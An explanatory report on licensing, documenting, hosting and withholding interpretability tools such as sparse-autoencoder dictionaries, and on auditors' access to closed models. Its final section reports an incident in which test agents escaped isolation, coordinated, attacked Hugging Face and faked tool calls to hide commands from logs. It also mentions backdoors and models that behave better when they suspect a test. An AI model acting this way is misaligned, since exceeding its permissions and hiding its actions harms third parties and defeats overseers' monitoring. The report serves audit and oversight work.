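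Google's terms define "Model Derivatives" in three parts. The first is "modifications to Gemma", which leaves out dictionaries, because training one doesn't change the model. The second is "works based on Gemma", which the terms don't explain. The third is any other machine learning model "created by transfer of patterns of the weights, parameters, operations, or Output" of Gemma so that it will "perform similarly to Gemma". This expressly includes distillation, or training one model to imitate another, when it uses "intermediate data representations", a phrase that describes activations well.

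A dictionary learns from Gemma's activations, but it probably falls outside the third part because it can't answer a question or continue a sentence, so it hardly performs like Gemma. Transcoders are a harder case, because they are meant to reproduce what Gemma's MLPs compute, and a full set can replace every MLP in the model. An NLA for Gemma is almost certainly a derivative, since both halves are further-trained copies of Gemma. A probe is the least likely to be a derivative, because it only sorts activations into groups.

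A broad reading of the remaining phrase, "works based on Gemma", would cover every dictionary and probe, but it would also cover a research paper about Gemma, which Google can hardly have meant. A court seems more likely to adopt a narrower reading, although nobody can say which works it would include.

The terms exclude Gemma's "Outputs" from the definition, and Google claims no rights in them. The wording suggests that recorded activations are not outputs, because the passage on distillation lists intermediate representations separately from outputs. The exclusion is therefore a weak basis for arguing that anything trained on activations is free of conditions.

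Meta's licence sets conditions on distributing "the Llama Materials (or any derivative works thereof)" but doesn't define derivative works. California law governs the licence, and a court there would probably start with the meaning in US copyright law. One condition doesn't depend on whether a dictionary is a derivative work. Anyone who uses Llama or its "outputs or results" to train an AI model, and then distributes that model, must put "Llama" at the beginning of its name. This plausibly applies to a dictionary, which is a small trained network. The name of Goodfire's dictionary begins with "Llama", which is consistent with the rule but doesn't show whether Goodfire thought it also had to use Meta's licence.

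Apache 2.0 lets people put their own terms on derivatives of a model as long as they keep the original notices. *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B*, a dictionary made outside Alibaba, has an Apache licence and none of the restrictions on Alibaba's Qwen-Scope. It is a limited substitute because it covers only one layer, but it shows that an auditor who can't accept those restrictions can commission a new dictionary.

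Catalogue labels don't help in choosing or reading a licence. Hugging Face lists one *Qwen-Scope* dictionary as "Finetuned" from its base model, which would make the dictionary a modified copy of the model. The label is technically wrong and has no legal weight.

### Whether anyone owns the weights

A licence normally permits something that copyright would otherwise forbid, but it is unclear whether copyright covers model weights. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) notes that the main US intellectual property statutes don't define "model weights", so lawyers have to argue from general principles.

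US copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea, but not systems, processes or methods of operation. In *Baker v. Selden* (1879), the Supreme Court held that copyright in a book about bookkeeping gave its author no control over the bookkeeping system, and later courts applied the same reasoning to software. Under the statute, a derivative work must incorporate protected expression from an earlier work. In *Shadow Derivatives*, McCabe (2026) applies the distinction between expression and function to model weights, arguing that they are internal states that let a system make predictions and that nobody can read them as expression. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, also conclude that weights are largely not copyrightable.

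If they are right, a dictionary can't be a derivative work under US copyright law, because the model contains no protected expression. The same reasoning applies to the dictionary itself, since its numbers also come from an optimisation process. Google may therefore have no copyright in Gemma Scope's dictionaries, and users may have no duty to give credit, because CC BY's conditions don't apply to uses that need no permission. Code and documentation written by people are more likely to be protected. Feature labels written by a language model may not be, since Chambers finds that US law does not deem anyone the author of a computer-generated work.

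Developers can still rely on contract. Google's terms bind anyone who uses Gemma, "regardless of the source that you obtained it from", and require redistributors to pass the restrictions on. Henderson and Lemley give two reasons to doubt that this is enough. Courts in some parts of the United States won't enforce a contract that forbids copying material copyright doesn't protect, and a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. If an audit firm gives a regulator a Gemma dictionary that someone outside Google trained, and the regulator never uses Gemma itself, the regulator has a good argument that it never accepted Google's terms.

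McCabe is more cautious. He accepts that contracts over AI models can be legitimate, but asks courts to look harder at those that create exclusive control over things copyright deliberately leaves unowned. The American arguments may not apply in other countries. The European Union has a separate right that protects investment in databases, and Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* considers whether that right could cover weights.

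The courts have had little chance to settle any of this. When Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2024, no model developer had sought damages or an injunction for a breach of its terms, even against people who used image generators to make non-consensual intimate images. A lawsuit against an auditor would therefore be surprising. But a term of doubtful validity can still deter an audit firm almost as much as a valid one, because the firm's clients and insurers expect it to follow the licences it accepts, and it may need the developer's cooperation on its next job.

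One reason Henderson and Lemley give for not enforcing such terms is that the terms discourage good-faith research. They acknowledge that developers would then have fewer ways to stop misuse, and they would prefer legislation that separates harmful uses from acceptable ones. The lack of enforceable terms seems a fairly small loss for interpretability artifacts, because someone who wants to misuse an open model can retrain it directly and has little need of a dictionary.

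### Choosing a licence for a new artifact

Publishers who want auditors to use their artifacts can choose among several standard licences.

| Licence | Paid audits | Conditions on passing files on | Main concern for an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Allowed | Keep the copyright and permission notice | Written for software; no express patent licence |
| Apache 2.0 | Allowed | Include the licence, keep notices, mark changed files | Written mainly for software |
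| CC BY 4.0 | Allowed | Give credit, link to the licence, note changes | Excludes patents; a poor fit for code |
| CC BY-NC 4.0 (non-commercial) | Mostly barred | As for CC BY, and non-commercial use only | Unclear for charities and publicly funded auditors |
| Use-restricted, such as Gemma's and Llama's | Usually allowed | Pass on the developer's terms | Safety tests may resemble prohibited uses |
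| OpenMDW 1.0 | Allowed | Include the licence and keep notices | Newer and less familiar to lawyers |

MIT, Apache 2.0 and CC BY would all serve an auditor well, and the differences between them rarely matter for a file of numbers. Apache's advantages for an audit firm are its patent licence and its irrevocable copyright permission, which lets the firm keep its evidence. CC BY permission ends automatically if the user breaches the licence, but returns if they fix the breach within 30 days of discovering it.

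OpenMDW, which the Linux Foundation published in 2025, is a single licence for the weights, code, labels and sample activations that a release typically contains. The older licences were each designed for only some of these. OpenMDW also grants permission under copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights, so the publisher doesn't have to know which of these rights exist in a dictionary. This makes it a sensible default for a new release, though a publisher whose users already know Apache loses little by staying with it.

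Non-commercial licences exclude many of the people who do audits. Creative Commons defines non-commercial use as "not primarily intended for or directed towards commercial advantage or monetary compensation". A firm that charges for its audit fails this test fairly clearly. A university group that takes a developer's money for the same work might fail it too, because the definition covers commercial use by non-profits too. A publisher who wants to allow audits but stop competitors from selling a dictionary should add written permission for auditing.

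Use restrictions have a better rationale, since developers don't want to license fraud or weapons work. An explicit exception for testing whether a model behaves badly would make them less harmful to audits. Without one, an auditor has to trust the developer not to enforce the restrictions against such testing.

### Three users and three artifacts

The grid covers an academic, a paid audit firm and a regulator who each want to use the same three dictionaries. It is based on every term as written, leaving aside the doubts about enforcement. The Qwen-Scope entries follow the caution on its card, but the LICENSE file could add further conditions.

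| User and task | Gemma Scope 2 with Gemma 3 | Goodfire's dictionary with Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen-Scope with Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic: read and steer features, then publish | Allowed, with credit | Allowed | Allowed |
| Academic: elicit harmful answers and print examples | Unclear | Unclear | Barred, read literally |
| Audit firm: read features for a fee | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
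| Audit firm: steer features for a fee | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear |
| Audit firm: suppress a feature in a client's live product | Allowed | Allowed | Barred, read literally |
| Audit firm: give the client the model and dictionary | Allowed, with Google's terms | Allowed, but barred for a client over Meta's user limit without permission | Unclear for the dictionary |
| Regulator: read features | Allowed, if it can accept the terms | Allowed, if it can accept the terms | Allowed |
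| Regulator: steer features for an enforcement case | Allowed, if it can accept the terms | Allowed, if it can accept the terms | Unclear |

The academic has the fewest problems because all three sets of terms permit research. The only difficulty is the test for harmful answers, which is a problem for every user. An academic could publish a description of the harmful text instead of the text itself, which would at least avoid conflict with the word "disseminate" in the Qwen caution.

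The audit firm can do most of its work with the Gemma and Llama dictionaries. If it retrains Goodfire's dictionary on a client's customised Llama and hands over the result, it should keep "Llama" at the start of the name. With Qwen-Scope, changing a model is riskier for the firm than studying one. Suppressing a feature in a live product is the clearest breach, since the aim is commercial and the product's behaviour changes, although Alibaba advertises a similar use. The firm could write to the Qwen team to describe the planned work and ask for permission. A written answer would be unusually useful because the card makes the owner's interpretation final.

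Unlike the other users, an official at a regulator outside the United States may lack the power to accept Google's or Meta's terms. Both companies require that whoever accepts for an organisation has the authority to bind it, and both send disputes to courts in California. The regulator could ask the audit firm to run the analysis and supply only the findings, or it could negotiate separate terms. Using Qwen-Scope for enforcement is also difficult, because collecting evidence against a company isn't obviously scientific research.

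### Service terms for closed models

Customers of a closed model never receive its files, so the developer's terms of service serve as the licence. McCabe, who negotiated technology contracts for twenty years, says these agreements usually treat the model as a service, define the customer's output narrowly, reserve all other rights for the developer and restrict how customers use what they receive. Under such an agreement, an auditor who sends a prompt may own the answer but has no claim to the activations that produced it.

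OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms also prohibit reverse engineering, but it is unclear what this means for a language model. The Leaflet's *The heart of AI is not the code, it is the weights* explains that courts in Britain, the European Union and India developed their rules for people who took programs apart by decompiling or disassembling them. An auditor who only sends prompts and reads the answers takes nothing apart, but using many queries to work out a model's parameters is much closer to what the clauses are meant to prevent.

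An auditor could train an open model on a closed model's answers until the two behave alike, and then study the open one with a dictionary. The results would be weak evidence about the closed model, since two models can give the same answers for different reasons. The method could also breach terms that prohibit customers from using outputs to build competing models. A copy made only for an audit doesn't compete with anything, but the developer initially decides whether to close the auditor's account.

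Most auditors are more likely to lose an account than to be sued. Henderson and Lemley found that developers had enforced their terms only by suspending accounts. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, report that companies had suspended researchers doing good-faith work without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. They also report that some researchers choose milder topics or share results only with close contacts. These observations come from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

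US copyright law poses a separate risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to bypass technical locks on copyrighted works, and the Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years. In 2024 it rejected an exemption for "trustworthiness" research on AI systems, as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported. According to HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*, the Office refused because there was too little evidence that section 1201 deterred researchers and because most of their methods don't bypass a lock.

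The second reason is good news for people who test models with prompts, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law welcomes it as a clarification in *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*. It is less useful to interpretability auditors, because getting a closed model's activations without the developer's consent would probably require defeating an access control, which section 1201 covers.

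The next round of exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) gives supporters of new exemptions until December 7, 2026 to submit evidence, and opponents until February 22, 2027. Evidence of deterrence is hard to collect because studies that researchers were afraid to start leave no record. Even if a petition succeeds, the terms of service would still apply.

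### Safe harbours for good-faith research

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who follow agreed rules. Longpre and colleagues ask AI companies for a legal safe harbour, which would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits if they follow the company's rules for disclosing flaws, and a technical one, which would protect their accounts from suspension. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, made the case to US policymakers, pointing out that Congress already encourages protections for security research.

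One objection is that people with bad intentions would call themselves researchers, and requests for weapons instructions look much the same whoever sends them. Longpre and colleagues propose that companies either let trusted universities or non-profits approve researchers in advance, or keep suspending accounts as they do now but offer a transparent appeal. Advance approval does more to keep out impostors, but it could recreate the favouritism that Longpre and colleagues criticise in company-run access programmes, with universities now deciding who gets access. Anyone can appeal, but only after the suspension has stopped the audit, so advance approval is better for an audit with a one-week deadline.

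In January 2026, HackerOne, a platform through which companies pay people to report security flaws, published a standard text that companies can adopt, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it agree to take no legal action over good-faith research, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service and to support researchers if a third party makes a claim against them. The promise is voluntary and covers only systems that the company owns or controls. If a bank adopts it for a chatbot that runs on another company's model, the bank can't promise anything on the model developer's behalf.

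A company also cannot bind prosecutors. In 2022 the US Department of Justice said it would stop charging good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. But in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*, HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, says this policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". A study of whether a model discriminates or deceives its users may not count as security research.

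Developers' own policies can be narrow in the same way. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic's disclosure policy protects testing done "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability. Researchers may do only what is needed to prove the flaw exists, and must notify the company before they publish. Anthropic says it supports publication and wants only to coordinate the timing. That is reasonable for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but the policy suits an audit less well. An auditor may need to measure how often a behaviour occurs across thousands of prompts, which goes well beyond proving that it exists. A finding such as "the model behaves better when it suspects a test" also gives the company nothing to patch before publication.

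A safe harbour protects only the access a researcher already has, which is its main limitation for interpretability. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that rigorous research often needs a model's internal representations, but a company could adopt both of their proposals and still give researchers only the model's text output.

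## Preparing a release that outsiders can use

If a publisher uploads a trained dictionary with only a licence, outsiders have to guess which model it fits, what its features mean and how much it misses. Supplying this information mostly means writing down what the publisher already knows, plus a few hours of checking.

### The exact model, layer and training text

Developers sometimes replace files in a model's repository without renaming it, so the model's name isn't enough to identify the version. Hugging Face gives every version of a repository its own identifier, which a publisher can include in the documentation and example code. The example code for *Qwen-Scope* loads the model by name alone, so it fetches whichever version is current.

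A release should describe the layer just as exactly. For each Qwen dictionary, Decode Research lists the attachment point under two names, blocks.0.hook_resid_post for one software library and model.layers.0 for another. Users of either library can then find the right place without working out the other's numbering.

Publishers can easily introduce mistakes when they reuse text between cards. In McDougall and colleagues' card for the 4-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 3, an example line describes the dictionaries as trained on the 270-million-parameter base model. The card also describes a folder of cross-layer transcoders, although its introduction limits those to the two smallest models. An auditor would probably notice the first mistake, since the repository name and the loading code both refer to the right model.

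A small settings file beside each dictionary is a better record than a sentence on a model card, because software can read it. Gemma Scope 2 has one for every dictionary. Goodfire's dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B apparently came without one that Neuronpedia could use. Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct SAE* page shows "No Configuration Found" where the settings would normally be.

Publishers should also include a worked example with its expected output. Qwen's code runs "The capital of France is" through the model and prints the active features, but the card doesn't list which features should appear. If it did, a user who had loaded the wrong model or layer would find out on the first run.

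The training text affects which concepts a dictionary can learn. Goodfire trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations, so an auditor can search it for a topic before relying on the dictionary to detect that topic. McDougall and colleagues took prompts from the same collection for their chat versions. Alibaba used private text for Qwen-Scope. A publisher that uses private text could still report what share of it is in each language and on each subject.

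### Reconstruction and benchmark scores

McDougall and colleagues use two measures of how well a dictionary rebuilds activations:

FVU = mean ‖x − x̂‖² / mean ‖x − x̄‖²

ΔL = L(x̂) − L(x)

FVU, the fraction of variance unexplained, is the dictionary's error divided by the error from always guessing the average activation, x̄, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than that guess. L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, and ΔL is how much that error grows when the rebuilt activations replace the real ones. Publishers need to report both FVU and ΔL. McDougall and colleagues found that residual-stream dictionaries consistently had a higher ΔL than dictionaries for MLP and attention outputs, although their FVU was about the same.

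The text used for the test matters too. McDougall and colleagues tested on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, drawn from the same kind of text as the training data. Auditors will often study other kinds of text, such as long conversations or records of an AI agent at work, so a second score on that text would be useful.

Other publishers report less. The *REINS-SAE* card gives the reconstruction error and the share of dead features, those that never activate (0.60% for the larger model), and warns that neither number establishes what a feature means. The training section of *Qwen-Scope* says that almost all the dictionaries have a negligible number of dead features, but gives no reconstruction score. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* mentions fidelity tests but gives only the average number of active features, 121 for the larger model and 91 for the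 smaller.

Benchmark scores are informative only if the benchmark resembles the auditor's task. Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* reports that narrower dictionaries with fewer active features were better for steering, while wider ones are likely to be better for classifying text. A publisher should therefore state the intended use.

Goodfire also reports a weakness in its steering test, in which a Claude model rated the steered answers. The company steered Llama to talk like a pirate and asked it about the Andromeda galaxy. At the highest steering strength it describes, every factual claim in the answer was wrong, but the rating stayed high, presumably because Claude hadn't been asked to check the facts. Other publishers who use a model as a judge should release its instructions and some sample answers.

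### How feature labels were made and how often they are wrong

Auditors usually search for features by label, so wrong labels can mislead them more directly than a poor reconstruction score can. In most releases, a language model writes the labels. McDougall and colleagues tested theirs by giving a model each label with a shuffled set of passages and asking it to pick out the ones that activated the feature. A high score means the label helps predict the feature's activity.

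Manual checks of the passages have been less favorable. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) describes a check of 200 random features from a Gemma Scope 2 dictionary for the 27-billion-parameter chat model. For 155 features, the passages had no coherent theme. Of the other 45, only 23 (11.5% of the sample) had an accurate label on Neuronpedia. The dictionary had about 262,000 features, one of the two widths Google generally recommends.

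Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, found a higher figure for a narrower dictionary. They gave three interpretability researchers a tool for sorting all 16,384 features at one layer of Gemma 2 9B. The researchers judged between 45% and 51% of the features to be well explained and classified most of the rest as noise, meaning they had no coherent pattern to describe. These percentages are rough, because each researcher made fewer than 170 judgments by hand and a classifier extended them to the other features. On a later check that concentrated on hard cases, the classifier did much worse than the researchers had.

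Kim and colleagues also tried sorting the features by automatic scores alone. This caught only 10% of the noisy features and rated 58% of them as well explained. Flaws in the scores may be partly responsible. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) found structural cues in Neuronpedia's stored scoring data that can predict the result without the label.

A label can also be accurate and still fail to identify a feature. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed 722 features that researchers had labelled by hand. There were only 235 different labels, 82.1% of the features shared theirs with at least one other, and "plural nouns" applied to 101. McCann measures the remaining ambiguity as

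H = Σ (nₐ / N) · log₂ nₐ

where N is the number of features and nₐ is the number that share label a. The result is 2.85 bits, so a person who knows only the label is left with about seven candidates (2 to the power 2.85). The sample is heavy on grammar, which probably makes duplication look more common than it is across a whole dictionary, although McCann expects machine-written labels to be at least as repetitive.

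Standard scoring can't detect this problem because it never compares a feature with similar ones. McCann proposes a test that, for each feature, finds the others that are active on the most similar texts, then checks whether a judge can use the feature's label to tell its texts from theirs. With McCann's suggested settings, this costs about 32 times as much as the standard test, so a publisher might run it only on features related to safety.

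A publisher with 131,072 labels, too many to check by hand, can check a random sample of 200. The researchers in Kim and colleagues' study took under a minute per feature to decide whether a label was good, so 200 would take about three hours. A sample of that size is enough to estimate the share of good labels to within about seven percentage points. The publisher should also mark features that have no label. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), 27 of the 140 Gemma 3 features looked up on Neuronpedia had no label.

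Feature labels change, so each one needs a date and the name of the model that wrote it. Neuronpedia's *Fall update* describes how the site replaced many of its Gemma Scope labels in late 2025 with ones from a newer method. An auditor who wrote down a label before then may now find a different one on the same feature.

The labels should also be in the same repository as the dictionary. Goodfire's card for its Llama 3.3 70B dictionary refers readers to the company's Ember service for labels, but in February 2026 Goodfire announced that it had deprecated its demo interface and API. Neuronpedia had already written its own labels for the dictionary, so auditors can still search it, though not necessarily with Goodfire's labels.

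### File format and licence file

Qwen's and Goodfire's dictionaries are PyTorch .pt files, which use Python's pickle system and can contain instructions that run when someone opens the file. Recent versions of PyTorch block most of these instructions by default, but an auditor may have an older version on a machine that also holds a client's confidential model. The safetensors format stores only numbers and their descriptions. Converting a dictionary to safetensors takes minutes, and users then don't have to decide whether to trust the publisher before opening the file.

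The licence file is even easier to include, but publishers often leave it out. Qwen's model card for Qwen3-Coder-Next gives the licence as Apache 2.0 and links to a LICENSE file, but a user reported that the file didn't exist. It was also missing from a version in another format and from the copy on ModelScope, a Chinese model-sharing site. The user pointed out that Qwen's documentation elsewhere says each repository includes a licence file, so this was probably an oversight.

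Model publishers very often leave out the full licence text. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked 4,077 models labelled with one of three permissive licences and found that 95.8% lacked the text. Only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice. Among the GitHub applications in the study, 74.2% had both, so software developers seem much more likely than model publishers to include them.

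Jewitt and colleagues argue that a label alone leaves users unsure what they may do, because the permission and its conditions are in the licence text. A publisher who labels a model Apache 2.0 would have trouble suing someone who relied on the label. But an audit firm's lawyers may still want the text, and the firm can't pass on a notice that the publisher left out.

### The size of the job

The Qwen dictionary described earlier has about 537 million parameters per layer and nearly 26 billion across all 48 layers, while the model itself has 30.5 billion. At four bytes per parameter, each layer takes about 2.1 gigabytes and the full set takes 103 gigabytes. Qwen put each layer in its own file, so an auditor can download just one layer.

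Training the tools takes far more storage than distributing them, because they are trained on a model's activations. Saving activations from all 48 layers of a model for half a billion tokens would take about 98 terabytes at two bytes per number. A publisher can avoid storing this much by computing activations as needed and then discarding them, or by covering only one layer, which takes about 2 terabytes.

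Google's releases were much larger. For the first Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind (2024) saved about 20 pebibytes of activations and used about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues stored about 110 petabytes and trained more than a trillion parameters. Few organisations could match that, which helps explain why individuals usually publish a dictionary for one middle layer.

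### Hosting for people who can't run the model

Running the model is often harder than loading the dictionary. Qwen's example code uses four bytes per number, so the model takes about 122 gigabytes of memory before it processes any text. Neuronpedia, SAELens and interp-engine each solve part of this problem.

Neuronpedia removes the most work for outside users, because it runs many of the models itself. Each feature has a page with its label and the passages that activated it most. For models with live support, a visitor can enter a prompt, see which features respond, steer the model and draw attribution graphs. Programs can do the same through an API. When the site added Goodfire's dictionary, users could send up to four prompts of 256 tokens in one request. That is enough to explore an idea but slow for thousands of tests. Not everything on the site has live support. In mid-2026, visitors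 could browse the features of *Qwen-Scope* but had to ask Neuronpedia's team to enable prompts.

Lin (2025) announced in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that anyone could run a copy of the site on their own machines, publicly or privately, and released more than 4 terabytes of its data, including over 50 million feature explanations. A private copy is better for an audit firm with confidential prompts, because the public site would receive whatever the firm typed. Publishers can also export their own activations and labels for others to import into their copies.

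SAELens is a Python library from Decode Research for people who have the necessary hardware. The user names a release and a dictionary, and the library downloads the dictionary file and its settings in a standard form. A publisher who gets a dictionary into the SAELens catalogue saves users from writing their own loading code, where mistakes about layers and scaling tend to occur.

*Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) describes Neuronpedia's tool for running a model and reading or changing its activations. The tool uses the same names for 34 attachment points in every model it supports. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it processes text more than 40 times as fast as the Transformers library. It also has a calculator that recommends a graphics card for a given model and task.

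Lin's team compared the engine's output with other software on more than 50 models and found several errors in the other programs. This comparison may matter more to auditors than the engine's speed, because the dictionary will still produce a plausible list of features if a program returns slightly wrong activations.

### What Goodfire removed

Goodfire deliberately removed about 30% of the features from its dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.5% from the one for Llama 3.3 70B. Both figures include dead features, whose removal doesn't affect an audit, so outsiders can't tell how many working features are missing. According to McGrath's *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire*, the removed categories were harmful or dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviours. Goodfire says most of the harmful features related to graphic descriptions of crimes, which the dictionaries had learned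 from the chat data.

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a company's customised Llama is drawing on ideas about violence when it answers certain customers. The relevant feature may no longer be in the dictionary, and the list of remaining features won't show that one is missing. The missing part of the activation ends up in the reconstruction error. The auditor could check whether this error is larger on violent text than on similar harmless text, but a larger error could also mean that the dictionary was trained on little violent text.

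Safety researchers can email Goodfire to ask for the full set, and the company considers each request. This is a form of gated release, in which a publisher gives files only to people who apply or accept conditions. It is a reasonable compromise, but auditors need to know enough about the gap to decide whether to apply. Goodfire's card mentions that the company removed "toxic features" but doesn't list them. A publisher could disclose removals without giving away the features themselves:

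- separate counts of dead features and features removed for safety
- the original number of each removed feature, with the others keeping their numbers
- a broad category for each one, such as violent crime
- the method used to select them
- reconstruction scores before and after the removal, including on the affected kinds of text
- who may apply for the full set, and how long a decision takes

The selection method matters because automatic labels contain errors. A publisher who removes features by searching the labels for alarming words will delete some harmless features and miss some harmful ones. Nothing on the list would help anyone steer a model, since steering requires the feature's direction.

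### Whether to withhold more

One reason to withhold an artifact is that people could use it to make a model behave badly. The Qwen team's experiments give this some support. The team first tried steering a model towards better answers during training, with little success. It then steered the model into endless repetition to create examples of what to avoid, which worked well. The team concluded that "undesirable behaviors are easier to induce than correct ones". It acknowledges that interpretability research doesn't yet have sufficient safeguards against misuse, but it released all 544 dictionaries with a prohibition on harmful uses.

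With open models, though, an attacker can retrain the model. Goodfire didn't believe that publishing dictionaries for the leading open models of the time meaningfully affected risks such as biological weapons, because the models weren't capable enough. Removing features to prevent misuse therefore seems hard to justify. Goodfire's stronger reason is that a company may not want to hand out a control for graphic content. Removal also offers limited protection, because the training conversations are public and anyone with enough computing power could train a new dictionary on them.

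In 2023 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, argued that understanding how AI models work may also show people how to make them more capable, and that interpretability researchers should keep such insights private. He guessed that the field wasn't yet close to them, and he accepted that secrecy would slow its growth. But he expected that if the field became successful enough to matter for safety, it would find serious capability improvements first, and that it would have to stop sharing its work publicly before then. He favoured a network of people in different organisations who share findings freely among themselves and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. He also thought it much more important to keep direct work on capabilities private than interpretability research.

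A reply to *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* argues that although people should hold back work they strongly suspect will advance capabilities, there is no reason to single out interpretability. On this view, researchers need a specific reason to expect harm before they withhold results, as physicists had when they withheld some results on nuclear fission.

Much of the early debate was about H3, a language-model design whose developers had drawn on interpretability research. *Interpretability externalities case study* used H3 as an example of the danger, but a reply to it argued that H3 should barely change anyone's mind, since attempts to build extra structure into neural networks almost never pay off in the long run. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits close study of attention with many fundamental improvements to models. It defends the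 field's usefulness, but the same evidence supports Soares's worry.

*Qwen-Scope* is more recent evidence that published dictionaries can improve models. The Qwen team used them to discourage models from switching languages unexpectedly, and cut the problem by more than half in most of its tests. Adding the steered examples of repetition to training also raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score on a multilingual maths test to 82.4%, against 77.6% with the ordinary method, though its score on an instruction-following test was about a point lower. These are useful repairs, but nothing like the advances Soares had in mind. They also make auditing harder, because once a developer has trained a model to suppress a feature, a low reading on that feature is weaker evidence that the behaviour has gone.

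Soares's argument applies better to new methods than to most artifacts. The leading developers learn little from a dictionary made by a known method for last year's open model, because they can train better ones for their own models. If a publisher discovers a training technique while making the dictionary, it can withhold the technique and still release the dictionary. Sharing artifacts only within a trusted network would also hinder audits. In a discussion of the H3 case, one commenter suggested giving some advances only to the safety teams at AI companies and a group of outside researchers who agree not to pass them on. An auditor outside that group couldn't use the tools, and one inside it might be unable to show a client or regulator how they reached a finding.

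Gated release is therefore best kept for the few files that pose a specific danger, such as a probe that attackers could use to practise avoiding detection. It depends on someone continuing to answer applications. Goodfire's full dictionaries are available only by emailing the company, which has already deprecated the accompanying service. A publisher could reduce the risk of requests going unanswered by giving a university or public institute a second copy and the authority to approve requests.

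## Getting access to the internals of a closed model

An auditor needs activations to use a dictionary or probe on a closed model, and only the developer can supply them. Developers were supplying almost none when Casper and colleagues reviewed outside audits in 2024. As far as the public knew, auditors of the leading models had sent prompts and read the answers, sometimes with the help of a short document about the model.

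Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is too little for a rigorous audit. A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so a black-box auditor has to guess which ones will reveal a problem. Guessing works badly for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off only by a particular trigger. The auditor also can't study the model separately from the filters around it. And a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

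Companies have argued the opposite. In 2021 Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. The claim is somewhat plausible for source code, which reveals little about what a trained network does, but much less so for activations. Still, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) compared three audit tasks in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* and found that access to internals mattered far more for some than for others.

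### What auditors have received since

By January 2026, outsiders were getting somewhat more access. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators could sometimes read a model's written reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic had also given the British and American government institutes several versions of their safety classifiers, along with the classifiers' scores. But no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model.

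The outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 also had less than a week, although the EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones. A short deadline would limit an interpretability audit more than most, because auditors have to choose a layer, build or check a tool, and then follow up on the results.

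The most detailed public record of what a developer will allow comes from an incident. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Their report is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which Redwood Research also published. It sets out the terms:

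- The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. These covered which models took part, their instructions, actions and reasoning, whether they concealed anything or collaborated, and whether the benchmark contributed. How training had produced the behaviour was out of scope, as were OpenAI's safeguards and its planned fixes.
- OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. The investigators could ask for more data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves.
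- They couldn't query the research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.
- METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 of free API credits.
- OpenAI could redact anything non-public, apart from the general scope and terms of the engagement.

OpenAI had planned for two days and then invited the investigators back twice, and the extra time changed the findings. On the first two visits, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. On the third, they received 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. They learned only then that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of a project, was an agent's name.

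The investigators' main evidence was text, but at least 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had faked, so the log showed one command when the agent had run another. Activations might have helped the investigators examine concealment. A model's activations disappear unless someone saves them, but anyone with the weights can recompute them by running the old transcript through the model. The investigators could not do this for the main model.

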